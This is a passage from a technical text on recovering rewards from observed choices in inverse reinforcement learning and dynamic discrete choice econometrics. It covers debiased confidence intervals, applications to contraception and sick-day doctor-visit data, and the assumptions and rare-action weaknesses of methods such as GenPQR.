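A policy's total of discounted reward and bonus is therefore lower than the expert's by the policy's expected discounted Kullback-Leibler divergence from the expert. The policy that always stays earns more reward than the expert but no bonus, and its total is 0.45 lower.

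### Confidence intervals

A flexible classifier usually smooths the choice probabilities, which biases every estimate computed from them. The bias can shrink more slowly than the random error, so ordinary confidence intervals may miss the true value far too often. Van der Laan and colleagues remove most of this bias by adding a correction computed from the data.

In the simplest case, a single decision, an analyst wants the average of log π(a) under some policy η but has only an estimate π̂ of the expert's policy π. The correction adds the average of η(a)/π̂(a) − 1 over the expert's recorded actions, which would be zero if π̂ were exact. Suppose the expert takes an action 20% of the time, the classifier's estimate is 25%, and η always takes that action. The uncorrected figure is log 0.25 = −1.39, while the true one is log 0.20 = −1.61. The correction is 0.20/0.25 − 1 = −0.20, which brings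 the figure to −1.59 and reduces the error from 0.22 to 0.02.

For decisions over time, the estimator weights each recorded transition by how much more often η would reach that state and take that action, and adds a similar term for errors in the estimated values. The theory requires every action to have probability above some positive minimum, and the error in log π to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of trajectories.

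In simulations with two state variables, four actions and 10,000 trajectories, the correction reduced the bias in the value of a fixed policy from 0.082 to 0.014. Nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in 97.0% of 300 repetitions. When the target was the value of an expert who plans again with a different set of actions, the bias fell from 0.064 to 0.009, and the intervals contained the true value 94.3% of the time, compared with 90.0% with 2,500 trajectories.

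Van der Laan and colleagues also applied the method to two datasets that economists had studied in the 1990s. For one, from Hotz and Miller's study of contraception, they linked surveys of 2,104 couples and estimated what would happen if sterilisation were not available. At γ = 0.95, the expected discounted number of births would change by −0.004 (95% interval −0.019 to 0.011). Most couples who would have chosen sterilisation would switch to temporary contraception.

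The other application, based on work by Donna Gilleskie, covers 731 episodes of acute illness among employed people in 1987. On each day of illness, a person decides whether to go to work and whether to see a doctor. The counterfactual rules out doctor's visits on the first three days. The table shows the predicted change in visits and two of the estimated rewards on the first day of illness, for three assumed discount factors. The anchor is working without a visit, which has a reward of zero. Brackets show 95% intervals.

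| Quantity | γ = 0.90 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in expected discounted visits | −0.225 (−0.251 to −0.198) | −0.225 (−0.253 to −0.197) | −0.232 (−0.263 to −0.200) |
| Reward for staying at home, no visit | 0.18 (−0.08 to 0.43) | 0.46 (0.15 to 0.77) | 0.86 (0.35 to 1.37) |
| Reward for working and visiting | −1.51 (−1.90 to −1.12) | −1.32 (−1.78 to −0.86) | −1.05 (−1.62 to −0.48) |

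The prediction about visits hardly depends on the discount factor, but the estimated reward for staying at home is statistically indistinguishable from zero at a discount factor of 0.90 and clearly positive at 0.99. The intervals account for sampling error given the discount factor and anchor, but not for the possibility that either is wrong.

In the same analysis, ruling out early visits raises the discounted reward by 0.38 at γ = 0.95. This figure leaves out the shocks, or equivalently the entropy bonus, so it does not mean that patients benefit from the restriction. Some people see a doctor because of circumstances that only the shocks represent. With the shocks included, an expert who follows the model can never gain from losing an option. For example, if an expert chooses between two actions with probabilities of 80% and 20%, removing the rarer one raises the average of the original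 log π from −0.50 to −0.22 but lowers the total including the bonus from 0 to −0.22.

### What each method takes on trust

GenPQR, the joint objective and least squares all need a discount factor, a scale for λ, and an expert who follows the softmax model. They differ in what determines f.

| Method | What settles f | When the result is the expert's own reward |
|---|---|---|
| log π alone | f = 0 | Every state is worth the same to the expert |
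| GenPQR | A known average reward in each state | The stated averages are right |
| Joint objective | A known anchor reward in each state | The anchor rewards are right |
| Least squares | The smallest mean squared reward under ρ | The true reward happens to be the smallest compatible one |

A more accurate classifier cannot correct a wrong entry in the middle column. In the phone example, anchoring the reward for "leave" at zero would still lead to a predicted change in the wrong direction, even if GenPQR or GLADIUS estimated the other rewards perfectly.

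Every method that starts from log π handles rarely taken actions poorly. Suppose the record has 1,000 visits to a state. For an action that the expert takes half the time, the standard error of the estimated log-probability is about 0.03. For an action taken 1% of the time, it is about 0.3. An action with a probability of 0.1% has a 37% chance of never appearing, in which case its observed frequency is zero and its estimated log-probability is minus infinity.

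GenPQR suggests clipping small probabilities and uses a minimum of 1% in its experiments. Clipping keeps the reward finite but biases it. An action with a true probability of 0.1% would get a log-probability of −4.6 instead of −6.9, which makes it look 2.3 units better than it is. If the rare action is also the anchor, its error enters the value of the state and spreads to the rewards of other actions, including those that lead to that state.

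The error bounds can overstate or understate this problem. If the smallest probability is 1%, GenPQR's bound on the squared error in log π is 200 times the policy's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the expert's. Belomestny and colleagues use a sharper inequality for the same step. It depends on the smallest probability only through its logarithm, and at 1% the corresponding factor is 6.6 times a fixed constant. But both bounds average over the expert's behaviour, so a rare action has little weight. If a new environment makes that action attractive, the error in its reward matters far more than it does in the average.

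Searching over a restricted class of rewards helps where data are sparse. Rust's linear cost function, for example, let decisions at ordinary mileages determine the estimated cost at mileages that few buses reached. A flexible cloned policy lacks this constraint. An analyst who trusts a simple form can still impose it after solving for the reward. Van der Laan and colleagues show how to find the weighted sum of features closest to the normalised reward, with confidence intervals for the weights.
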